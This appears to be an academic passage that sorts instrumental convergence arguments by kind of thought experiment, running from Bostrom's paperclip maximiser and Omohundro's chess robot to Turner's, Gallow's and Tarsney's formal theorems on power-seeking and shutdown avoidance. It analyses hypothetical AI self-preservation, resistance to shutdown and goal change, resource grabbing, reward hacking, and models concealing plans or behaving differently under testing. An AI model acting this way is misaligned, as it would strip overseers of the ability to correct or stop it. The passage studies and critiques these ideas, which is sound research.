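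The elevator gave physicists good reason to look for the bending of starlight, but the principle alone gave no reliable prediction of its size. In 1911 Einstein used the principle to calculate that the sun would bend a ray of light passing close to its surface by 0.83 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). His finished theory of 1915 gave about twice that, because the sun also curves the space around it. The principle describes only small regions, not how they fit together around the sun. Astronomers measured the bending during a solar eclipse in 1919, and their results favoured the larger figure.

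### A test for classifying a thought experiment

The elevator example shows that the two questions we started with are not enough. The following steps work for a whole thought experiment or for one part of it.

1. **List everything it assumes.** Include whatever we need to get from the phenomenon to the conclusion. To find missing assumptions, try to invent a theory that fits the imagined scene but not the conclusion.
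2. **Ask whether the assumptions form a theory that people accept on other grounds.** If they do, and the conclusion follows from it, the thought experiment is mediative. "Other grounds" means reasons that don't come from the thought experiment itself.
3. **Ask whether informed critics accept the phenomenon.** If they don't, and there is no such theory, the thought experiment is at best conjectural.
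4. **Ask whether the final theory is inferred or postulated.** If it follows from assumptions that critics accept, the thought experiment is direct. If someone proposes it because it would explain the phenomenon, we should treat it as we would a conjectural one, even if everyone accepts the phenomenon.

| Case | Main assumptions | Theory accepted on other grounds? | Do critics accept the phenomenon? | Inferred or postulated? | Verdict |
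|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metre stick | Special relativity | Yes | Yes | Inferred | Mediative |
| Stevin's chain | A loop at rest stays at rest; equal pulls cancel | No | Yes | Inferred | Direct |
| Newton's spheres | The cord could be taut in an empty universe; all motion is relative to something | No | No | Postulated | Conjectural |
| Elevator, up to the equivalence principle | All bodies fall alike; what holds for balls holds for light | None that implies the principle | Yes | Postulated | Treat as conjectural |
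| Elevator, from the principle to light | The equivalence principle | Yes today, but not in 1911 | Yes, if they accept the principle | Inferred | Mediative |

The verdict on the last row is the same for 1911 as for today, because the conclusion always depended on the principle. Physicists now have much better evidence for the principle, so they can be more confident in the conclusion.

None of these verdicts depends on whether Norton is right. If every thought experiment is an argument, then a mediative one argues from a theory, a direct one argues from assumptions that nearly everyone shares, and a conjectural one argues inductively that a theory is the best explanation of something that may not happen. These arguments still support their conclusions in different ways, so Norton's view is no reason to stop distinguishing them. But if he is right, a thought experiment supports its conclusion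 only as well as its premises do, and calling it Platonic adds no support.

If Brown is right instead, a few thinkers may have perceived a law of nature that their premises didn't prove, but a reader would still have to check the premises or look for other evidence.

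## Instrumental convergence: which kind of thought experiment is it?

In some of the best-known arguments about AI risk, we imagine a machine with a harmless goal and conclude that it would do great harm. These arguments depend on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for achieving a very wide range of final goals, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake.

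Nobody seems to have sorted these arguments by Brown's kinds before, so the sorting below is ours. The nearest precedent, *AI prediction case study 5*, classifies one of them as resting on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

### Paperclips, chess and coffee

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence, a system far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People now call it the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom first used it to show that an artificial mind need not have human goals. Later in the paper he used it to describe a possible accident, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goals and the machine turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

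In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. His example was a chess-playing robot, which he expected to be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) tells the story more fully. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win any if someone unplugs it, so it tries to prevent this, and it may kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. It also robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors.

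The usual wording of the thesis comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". For example, an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow remarks that Bostrom is humble about what a superintelligence would want, but not about how it would try to get it.

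The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) made the point about survival on a lecture slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### The mediative reading: start with a maximiser

We can read these stories as ways to work out what a particular theory of agents implies. The theory describes an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, as judged by its own goals.

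*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes Russell's version of the coffee case, which is simple enough to calculate. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no other reward. There is a probability *p* that a human will switch it off first, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot therefore presses the button however small *p* is, without any hatred or instinct for survival. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

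The mathematics is right, but it depends on the robot caring only about coffee. Suppose that harming the human counts as a loss of *c* by the robot's own values. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, so the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. If the human has a 1% chance of intervening, a loss of 0.02 is enough to stop the robot from pressing.

The result also depends on the robot being certain of its goal. Russell argues that a robot unsure of its objective would let people switch it off. Suppose there is a 60% chance that we want the coffee, which makes fetching it worth 1, and a 40% chance that fetching it would be a mistake, worth −1. If the robot goes ahead, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it lets a human who knows the answer stop it, it gets 1 when fetching is right and 0 when fetching is wrong, so its expected value is 0.6. The robot therefore does better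 if it doesn't disable the off-switch.

The mediative argument needs at least four premises.

1. The agent maximises expected utility.
2. It has a fixed final goal that lies at least partly in the future, and it is certain what that goal is.
3. Staying switched on and having more resources would help it achieve the goal.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs that help.

If all four premises are true of an agent, it will try to stay switched on and get more resources. As in other mediative cases, the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises together, but the story gives no evidence that they will be true of any real AI system.

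### The direct reading: start from common sense

Omohundro also gave the argument without any theory of rational choice. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that if your goal is to play good chess and you can't play once you are turned off, you should try not to be turned off. He says his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to his friends. Similar sentences cover getting resources, keeping one's goals and making copies of oneself. He applies them to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria.

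Instrumental convergence looks like a direct thought experiment, since it starts from claims that hardly anyone disputes and ends with a general law.

1. An agent with a goal has a reason to do whatever would help achieve it.
2. For most goals, staying switched on and having more resources would help.
3. Intelligent agents usually do what they have a reason to do.
4. So most intelligent agents will try to stay switched on and get more resources.

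The first two premises are secure. Omohundro admits that some "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, are exceptions, but these are consistent with the second premise, which covers only most goals.

The third premise is much weaker, because an agent can have a reason to do something and a better reason not to. For example, a keen player at a chess club may want to keep playing after ten, when the caretaker turns off the lights. She can't play in the dark, so she has a reason to stop him. She understands this, but she goes home because she has better reasons not to interfere. Omohundro describes what an agent "should" do to achieve one goal, which doesn't imply that an agent with several goals will do it.

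Stevin could generalise from one pair of slopes because his argument never used their particular lengths. Omohundro can likewise generalise about what is useful because his argument doesn't depend on chess. But a generalisation about behaviour also depends on what else each agent values, which could differ greatly between a bacterium, a company and a superintelligence. A direct argument therefore justifies confidence that survival and resources are widely useful, but much less confidence about what agents will do to get them.

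### The conjectural reading: start with the behaviour

A reader might also start with the behaviour. She pictures a paperclip machine, a chess robot and a coffee robot that have nothing in common except intelligence, yet all resist people who try to switch them off and gather more resources than anyone meant them to have. She then proposes that advanced agents share a general drive towards power, to explain why they behave alike.

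However, critics deny the phenomenon. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, Utrecht University, 2018) argues that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the search space that people have defined for it. For a chess program, that space consists of positions and moves. More computing power would let it look further ahead in the game, but no position on the board represents the machine being unplugged.

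This is a good reply to the claim that every chess program could kill people, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's mediative argument. He stipulates a robot that knows about plugs and roboticists and cares about future games, and a program that considers only moves on a board doesn't satisfy those premises.

Even if many advanced systems did seek power, there could be explanations other than a general drive. Their designers might have given them that goal, or they might have learned the behaviour by imitating people. And if the reader expects them to seek power only because she already believes in instrumental convergence, she can't use the expected behaviour as evidence for it. On this reading, the stories justify treating a general drive as a hypothesis worth investigating.

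None of these authors argues this way. They start with an agent's goal and infer its behaviour. But Omohundro's word "drive" may lead readers to mistake the inferred behaviour for an observed urge. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests something like a psychological tug. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

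### Which reading fits which text

| Case | What the argument starts from | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser (2003) | A superintelligence with one clear top goal | Mediative |
| Chess robot (2013 version) | Expected-utility maximisation | Mediative |
| Drives in one sentence (2016) | Everyday truths about means and ends | Direct |
| Bostrom's thesis (2012) | Everyday truths, and intelligence understood as skill at choosing means | Direct, with mediative parts |
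| Coffee remark | An everyday truth, or a robot that maximises expected reward | Direct as a remark, mediative as a calculation |

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would resist any change to its goal, because a machine whose top goal is X will see that wanting Y instead would make X less likely. Bostrom wrote that this reasoning applies to a superintelligence if it has "a definite, declarative goal-structure", but need not apply to humans, who may have no top goal. He gave this resistance to change as a reason to build machines with such a structure, since a machine that started out friendly would then choose to stay friendly.

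His 2012 thesis is harder to classify. His reasons for valuing survival and resources are mostly common sense, but he predicts behaviour from them partly by defining intelligence as instrumental rationality, which includes skill at planning and at reasoning about means and ends. An agent with these skills will notice what would be useful, but the definition doesn't imply that it will want the useful thing more than what it would have to give up.

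The stories also have a destructive use, which is their strongest. The chess robot refutes the claim that a machine with a harmless goal must itself be harmless, provided such a robot is possible, even if nobody is likely to build one. Many of Bostrom's conclusions are of this kind. He writes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would leave human interests alone. We can accept that without believing that such a machine would probably attack us, just as a Gettier case can refute a definition of knowledge without being common.

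### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together.

- **Goal Realization:** several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
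- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and, with the word "implying", infers Goal Pursuit from it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make the same inference when they summarise the case for concern in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They note that an AI system can't achieve its objectives if it no longer exists, and conclude from this that it "would likely prioritize its own continued operation".

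Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Goal Realization is true of money in his case, but he doesn't pursue money by every available means.

Thorstad could still be an expected-utility maximiser. If the money is worth 10 to him and the wrong he would do is worth −50, robbing the bank is worth −40, so he maximises utility by not robbing it. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks only because Omohundro gave it no goal besides chess. Both agents fit the same theory of rational choice, and they act differently only because they value different things.

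Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires agents to pursue their goals to an extreme degree. Nearly everyone wants some money, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad adds that most of us find the prospect of such control unappealing, so expecting to fail isn't the only reason we don't seek it.

Bostrom describes how even a modest goal could lead to unlimited acquisition. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly, and then check again. Say there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check finds and corrects half of the mistakes that remain. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if the agent loses nothing by checking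 and has nothing better to do, it will never stop.

If each check is as bad for the agent as a 0.1-point fall in its chance of success, it will stop after the third. Bostrom says the example works only if acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the agent. He also says an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks technology for gathering resources easily or has rivals as powerful as itself. So the direct argument supports Goal Realization well, but we can reach Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only by adding specific premises about the agent's values and situation.

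### The reply from misaligned goals

One could reply that an AI system might lack Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed this reply into an argument, which Thorstad restates as six claims about the period up to 2070.

1. **Possibility:** it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. **Incentives:** there will be strong incentives to build them.
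3. **Alignment difficulty:** it will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking:** some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. **Disempowerment:** the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** this loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

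A misaligned system has goals or behavior that people didn't intend or wouldn't want. Instrumental convergence supports the claims about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. If power helps with most goals, then a system with the wrong goals will probably have a use for power, and it is hard to find a useful goal that power wouldn't help with. The other four claims need separate evidence, such as evidence about technology and economics.

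Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of these conditional probabilities. As an illustration, if each were 0.7, the product would be 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that he thinks an AI catastrophe by 2070 is more than 10% likely. So a person can accept this argument, think humanity will probably be fine, and still be very worried.

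There are two main reasons to expect misaligned goals, and neither depends on the paperclip story. The first is that designers may reward the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game and steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. The second is that a system may learn a goal that matches the right one only during training. Thorstad mentions an agent trained to open chests with keys, which kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

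Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. For a catastrophe, the system must give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans (catastrophic underweighting), or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm (rapid swamping). For example, an agent might count our disempowerment as a loss of a million units and each paperclip as a gain of one. It would care about us more than about any one paperclip, but would still disempower us to make two million of them. Thorstad thinks that examples like the boat and the keys come nowhere near showing that misalignment will reach such a degree.

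### What GPT-4o said about curing cancer

Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system gives every living person tumours so that it can run more medical trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. Its answer was no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

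Thorstad takes this to illustrate how well language models understand morality and human instructions. Russell's story is most convincing if we imagine a machine that takes instructions literally because it can't tell what we mean, and GPT-4o could tell what was meant. But a machine might understand us and not care. Bostrom thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so his paperclip maximiser could know exactly what its programmers intended and go on making paperclips.

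The answer is also only the model's description of what it would do. When Grundmann's hiker judges at home whether she could jump the river, we have some reason to trust her, because she has jumped things before. GPT-4o has never been a superintelligent computer, and its training may have taught it to give acceptable answers without making it act on them.

Suppose a model with good values would refuse in words 99% of the time, and a dangerous one 95% of the time. If we began with a 20% probability that the model was dangerous, its refusal should lower that to

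(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.193.

So we should still think there is a 19.3% chance that it is dangerous. Thorstad makes a similar point in the same paper, admitting that a system that wanted to disempower us would have little reason to tell us its plans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also cite experiments in which models behaved differently when they thought they were being tested.

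### What the argument needs beyond the story

Thorstad says the argument from power-seeking needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents. Carlsmith can reply that his fourth premise is only about some misaligned systems. If he can show that people are likely to build and deploy at least one agent that would try to take over, he doesn't have to show that most possible agents would.

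This makes the argument easier to defend. Suppose developers deploy 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of having catastrophic goals. The chance that at least one has them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But developers use similar methods, so their systems may share the same faults. If either all of them have catastrophic goals or none do, the chance is 1%. And even if a system has such goals, people or other AI systems might stop it.

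Not all defenders claim to have established their conclusion. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". Cappelen and colleagues agree that an AI system could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, but say that instrumental convergence only has to lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points, alongside their other reasons for concern. They also suggest that catastrophe would be more likely if people treated AI systems badly, for instance by constantly destroying and replacing them. Thorstad's criticisms don't refute these modest claims. He argues that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which leaves open whether it is true.

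To settle how probable it is, we would need to know what future systems will be like. Carlsmith argues that people will build goal-pursuing systems because they are useful, or that training will produce them even if nobody intends it. Eric Drexler thinks that we could build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that safety depends on which goals systems actually develop, and that human intentions and training will constrain those goals. Survival and power could be useful for most possible goals but not worth pursuing for the goals of the systems we build.

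A system with dangerous goals would also need a way to gain power over humans. Bales and colleagues consider several: it might be far more capable than we are, very many copies of it might work together, or people might hand it power because it was useful, as when an army lets it control drones. Developers would also have to deploy it, which they might do because they were racing a competitor or because it had seemed safe in testing.

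Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give an AI system the goal of acquiring power. We would then not need instrumental convergence to explain why the system had that goal, so much of this dispute would be unnecessary.

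## What the mathematical results on power-seeking add

The stories about paperclip machines and coffee robots leave out much of what determines how an agent would behave. A mathematical model has to fill in these details by specifying which outcomes the agent can reach, how it chooses among them and which goals it might have. The model is then the background theory that the stories lacked. A scenario that relies on it becomes mediative, so its conclusion holds where the model holds, and the proof gives us no reason to expect it elsewhere.

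### A small shutdown case

Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we give each of the four outcomes a random value, independently and from the same range. The agent pursues the outcome it values most, which is equally likely to be any of the four. Three of them require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on let the agent choose among 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99/100.

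Now suppose that chance picks evenly among A, B and C, and that every value is uniform between 0 and 1. Staying on is then worth the average of the three values, *m*. Shutdown is worth less than *m* with probability *m*, and *m* is 1/2 on average, so staying on is better with probability 1/2. An agent that stays on can end up with the same three outcomes in both versions, but staying on has an advantage over shutdown only if the agent can choose among them.

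The figure of 3/4 also holds only if the agent loses no value by resisting shutdown. If the agent can choose again but has to give up an amount *c* of value to resist, staying on is best with probability 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. If *c* is 0.3, the probability falls to about 0.45.

Developers don't pick goals at random either. Suppose there is a 60% chance that training produces an agent that values the shutdown outcome most, and that otherwise its values are random. Staying on is then best with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Giving the agent 99 outcomes to choose from if it stays on, instead of three, raises this only to about 0.40. If training instead had a 60% chance of producing a goal that requires staying on, the probability would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. What we know about training can therefore change the probability much more than the number of outcomes the agent can reach.

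### Turner's theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this sort in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding them. In this model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards, on average.

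Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the current state, *V*\*(*s*) is the highest discounted total the agent can earn starting from it, and the average runs over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step.

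If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently shut off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the only state it can be in. An agent that can move to A, B or C and remain there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. An agent can have a lot of power in this sense without having any power over people.

Their main argument compares reward functions by swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown gets a reward of 9, A gets 6, B gets 4 and C gets 1, so shutdown is best. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and A, staying on is best. Every reward function that favours shutdown has a partner of this kind, and no two share a partner. So of all the ways to distribute four given rewards among the four outcomes, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. If the rewards are all different, 18 of the 24 ways favour staying on.

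Turner and colleagues call the set of all these rearrangements an orbit. By their definition, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as support its opposite. "Most" can therefore mean only half, though they give conditions under which some orbits have a clear majority. A claim can also hold for "most" reward functions without being probable, because the count gives every member of an orbit the same weight, but they acknowledge that developers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

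Keeping options open is provably optimal for most reward functions if the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and the agent has no other way to reach either set. In the shutdown case, outcome A is the copy of shutdown.

Another theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For any given state in which such an agent could stay forever, most reward functions lead it to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is one of these states, because an agent that is off can't move to another, so the agent tends to avoid it. Turner and colleagues apply this to a version of Pac-Man with arbitrary rewards in place of the usual score. For most of these reward functions, the best policy does not walk straight into a ghost, because the player can reach thousands of other long-run situations by staying alive.

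The counting argument fails if staying on leads to A, B or C at random. Staying on is then better only if shutdown is worth less than the average of all four outcomes. With rewards of 9, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 3.75, and staying on is better in three-quarters of the rearrangements. With rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 0, the average is 6, and shutdown is better in three-quarters of them. So the option that is better in most rearrangements differs between orbits.

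The theorems apply to agents that behave optimally in a finite world whose state they can fully observe. The theorem about long-run rewards predicts where an agent ends up, but not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

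### Agents that are not optimal

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems to "retargetable" decision-makers, which are roughly procedures that we can redirect from one outcome to another by changing their settings. For example, an agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 stays on three-quarters of the time across all 24 ways to distribute the rewards 9, 6, 4 and 1, though it often misses the best outcome. The result doesn't apply to a machine wired to switch off on request whatever its other settings are, because we can't redirect it in this way.

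Turner points out that useful training processes are often retargetable. He shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. He also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, but the theorems don't prove this.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a later theorem about trained agents. It assumes that training gives an agent some goal consistent with that training, and it covers all such goals. For example, suppose training fixes the value of shutdown at 0.9 but leaves the values of A, B and C random. The probability that at least one of them exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. If training had fixed shutdown at 0.5, the probability would be 0.875. This is closer to real AI development than assuming random goals, but we still have to assume that training produces a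 goal and that we know which goals are consistent with the training. As *The Veto Variable* notes, Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares represents resources directly. As Tarsney (2025) describes it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the model divides the world into separate regions, lets the agent distribute resources among them, and specifies how those resources produce more at the next step. We can use a model like this to work out when gathering resources benefits the agent, but the results hold only in a world where resources work as the model specifies.

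### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow sets aside the formal model of states and rewards and asks what we could predict about a rational superintelligence whose desires were random. He calls an act convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than if it picked an option at random, so with four options the probability must be above 1/4. He lets the agent care about the act itself as well as its results. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to interrupt its work to seize resources. An agent that wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by making itself smarter first.

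He assumes that the values of different possible worlds are independent, have the same average and are as likely to lie any given distance above it as below it. On these assumptions, given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. The chance version of the shutdown case is an example, since the agent chooses between only two acts, shutdown and a lottery.

With three or more options, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if values follow a normal distribution. An act that could lead to many different worlds is worth an average of their values, which tends to be close to the middle, so a more certain act is more often the best option and also more often the worst. The bias is small in one of Gallow's illustrations, where the probabilities of choosing the three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

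The agent also tends to prefer acts that give it more choices later. In a version of the shutdown case with more outcomes, suppose the agent is offered one prize a day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If the ten prizes have independent random values, the first is the best one time in ten, so the agent turns it down with probability 9/10.

But an agent can prefer more choices without preferring survival. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper, describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six but lets it choose again if it survives. With at most ten rounds, the agent has eleven possible plans: stop at any one of the ten rounds, or play roulette in all ten. Ten of these plans begin with roulette, so an agent that is equally likely to adopt any plan will probably start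 by risking its life.

Gallow also finds that the agent often tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change them and get the second prize. If it also cares whether its desires change, keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes and changing them gives it a third, so it keeps them two times in three. This assumes that the agent judges the change by the desires it has beforehand. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

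He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He also doesn't think his three biases make human extinction likely. A world without people might offer the agent fewer choices, and trying to eliminate them might leave a lot to chance. Even if a bias did favour extinction, it might raise the probability only slightly. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say it.

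A reader of the draft objected that comparing complete plans in pairs doesn't show which first step is best. In the shutdown case, the agent is as likely to prefer shutdown to A, B or C as the reverse. But the probability that staying on is best is still 3/4, because three of the four plans begin that way. Similarly, most of the best plans might begin with improving technology, even though no single plan is likely to beat another. Gallow had already replied that two biases pull in opposite directions, since more plans begin with seeking power but those plans leave more to chance. He does not know which bias is stronger in the reader's example. So his result about pairs of plans can't show that seeking power is not convergent as a first step.

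### How far power converges

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree with a finite number of outcomes. Choosing a strategy amounts to choosing a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that we are ignorant of its goals, so that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given value and we can't rule out any set of values. He doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

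He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions:

- **Weak:** an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position.
- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- **Absolute:** it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

Whether power is convergent depends on how we define it. On one definition, a position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. The agent can do at least as well in the more powerful position whatever its goal, and better for some goals, so its preference for that position is strictly convergent. For example, if our agent could stay on and still switch itself off later without penalty, staying on would keep all four outcomes open. Staying on would then be better with probability 3/4 and equally good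 otherwise. If the agent tossed a coin when indifferent, it would stay on with probability 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

Power is absolutely convergent if the stronger position expands the agent's options in every direction. Suppose one position gives outcomes A, B and C a third of the probability each, while another lets the agent shift up to a tenth of the probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three will choose the second position and accept some small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might expand an agent's options like this, but admits that this idealises quite a bit.

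Real choices usually open up some options and close off others, so Tarsney also compares positions after relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. Having more lotteries in this sense need not make a position more attractive. For example, going up might give outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, and those that prefer 2 to 1 go down. Each preference is equally likely, so the extra lottery makes no difference. Tarsney recovers strict convergence by requiring the relabelled copy of the smaller set to lie inside the larger one without touching its boundary.

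### Why power cannot rank every option

Tarsney then proves that, given only these assumptions about goals, no ranking of all possible positions is convergent, even in the weak sense. We can follow his proof with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome and leave the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2 and leave the others with 1/6 each.

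| Agent's values | Expected utility from eliminating one outcome | Expected utility from boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Most of the agents we might face will choose the first position if nearly all of them are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions allow both cases, so we can't tell which position an unknown agent would prefer until we know something about its goals.

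Absolute power is different because an agent that has it can bring about any outcome with certainty, including the one it likes best, so its expected utility is 1 in both rows of the table. No position is better for any agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The incompleteness of the ranking therefore matters less if future AI systems have a real chance of gaining almost complete control.

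They would still have to weigh the risk of failure. Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power either succeeds or leads to an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please agent would give up the second position for any chance of success above 1/2, while the easy-to-please agent would never give up the first position, which is already worth 1. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. His results predict much less in a world where nobody can get close to such power.

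One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but they would defer to anyone who suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer.

### What each result takes on trust

None of these results tells us what goals developers will actually give AI systems. They also rely on different further premises.

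| Result | Strongest conclusion | Premise it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Most reward functions favour keeping options open, and long-run optimisers tend to avoid shutdown | The agent is optimal, and counting rearrangements equally is a guide to real goals |
| Turner's extension | Many decision procedures that are not optimal have similar tendencies | Real systems are retargetable in the required way, and their likely settings resemble the ones in the count |
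| Theorem about trained agents | Power-seeking can also arise among goals that fit an agent's training | Training produces such a goal, and we know the range of goals that fit |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Gathering resources can pay off in their model | Real resources work as they do in the model |
| Gallow | Random desires favour less chance, more later choices and often unchanged desires | The values of different possible worlds are independent |
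| Tarsney | Power converges to some degree, and near-absolute power tempts most agents | The agent maximises expected utility, and our ignorance treats all outcomes alike |

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He makes three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues, whose model most later theorems build on.

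Thorstad first objects that the theorems prove the wrong claim. An agent that wants to save the whales could also have a reason to stay on, so a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show that an agent wants to disempower anyone. The theorems' definition of power doesn't solve this problem, because it covers any agent in a good position to achieve its goals, including one whose goal is to help us. This objection is sound, but resistance to shutdown still matters, as Thorstad recognises. If we plan to switch off a dangerous system when it misbehaves, we need some reason to think it won't stop us. The theorems give us reason to doubt that plan, even if they don't show how likely the system is to be dangerous.

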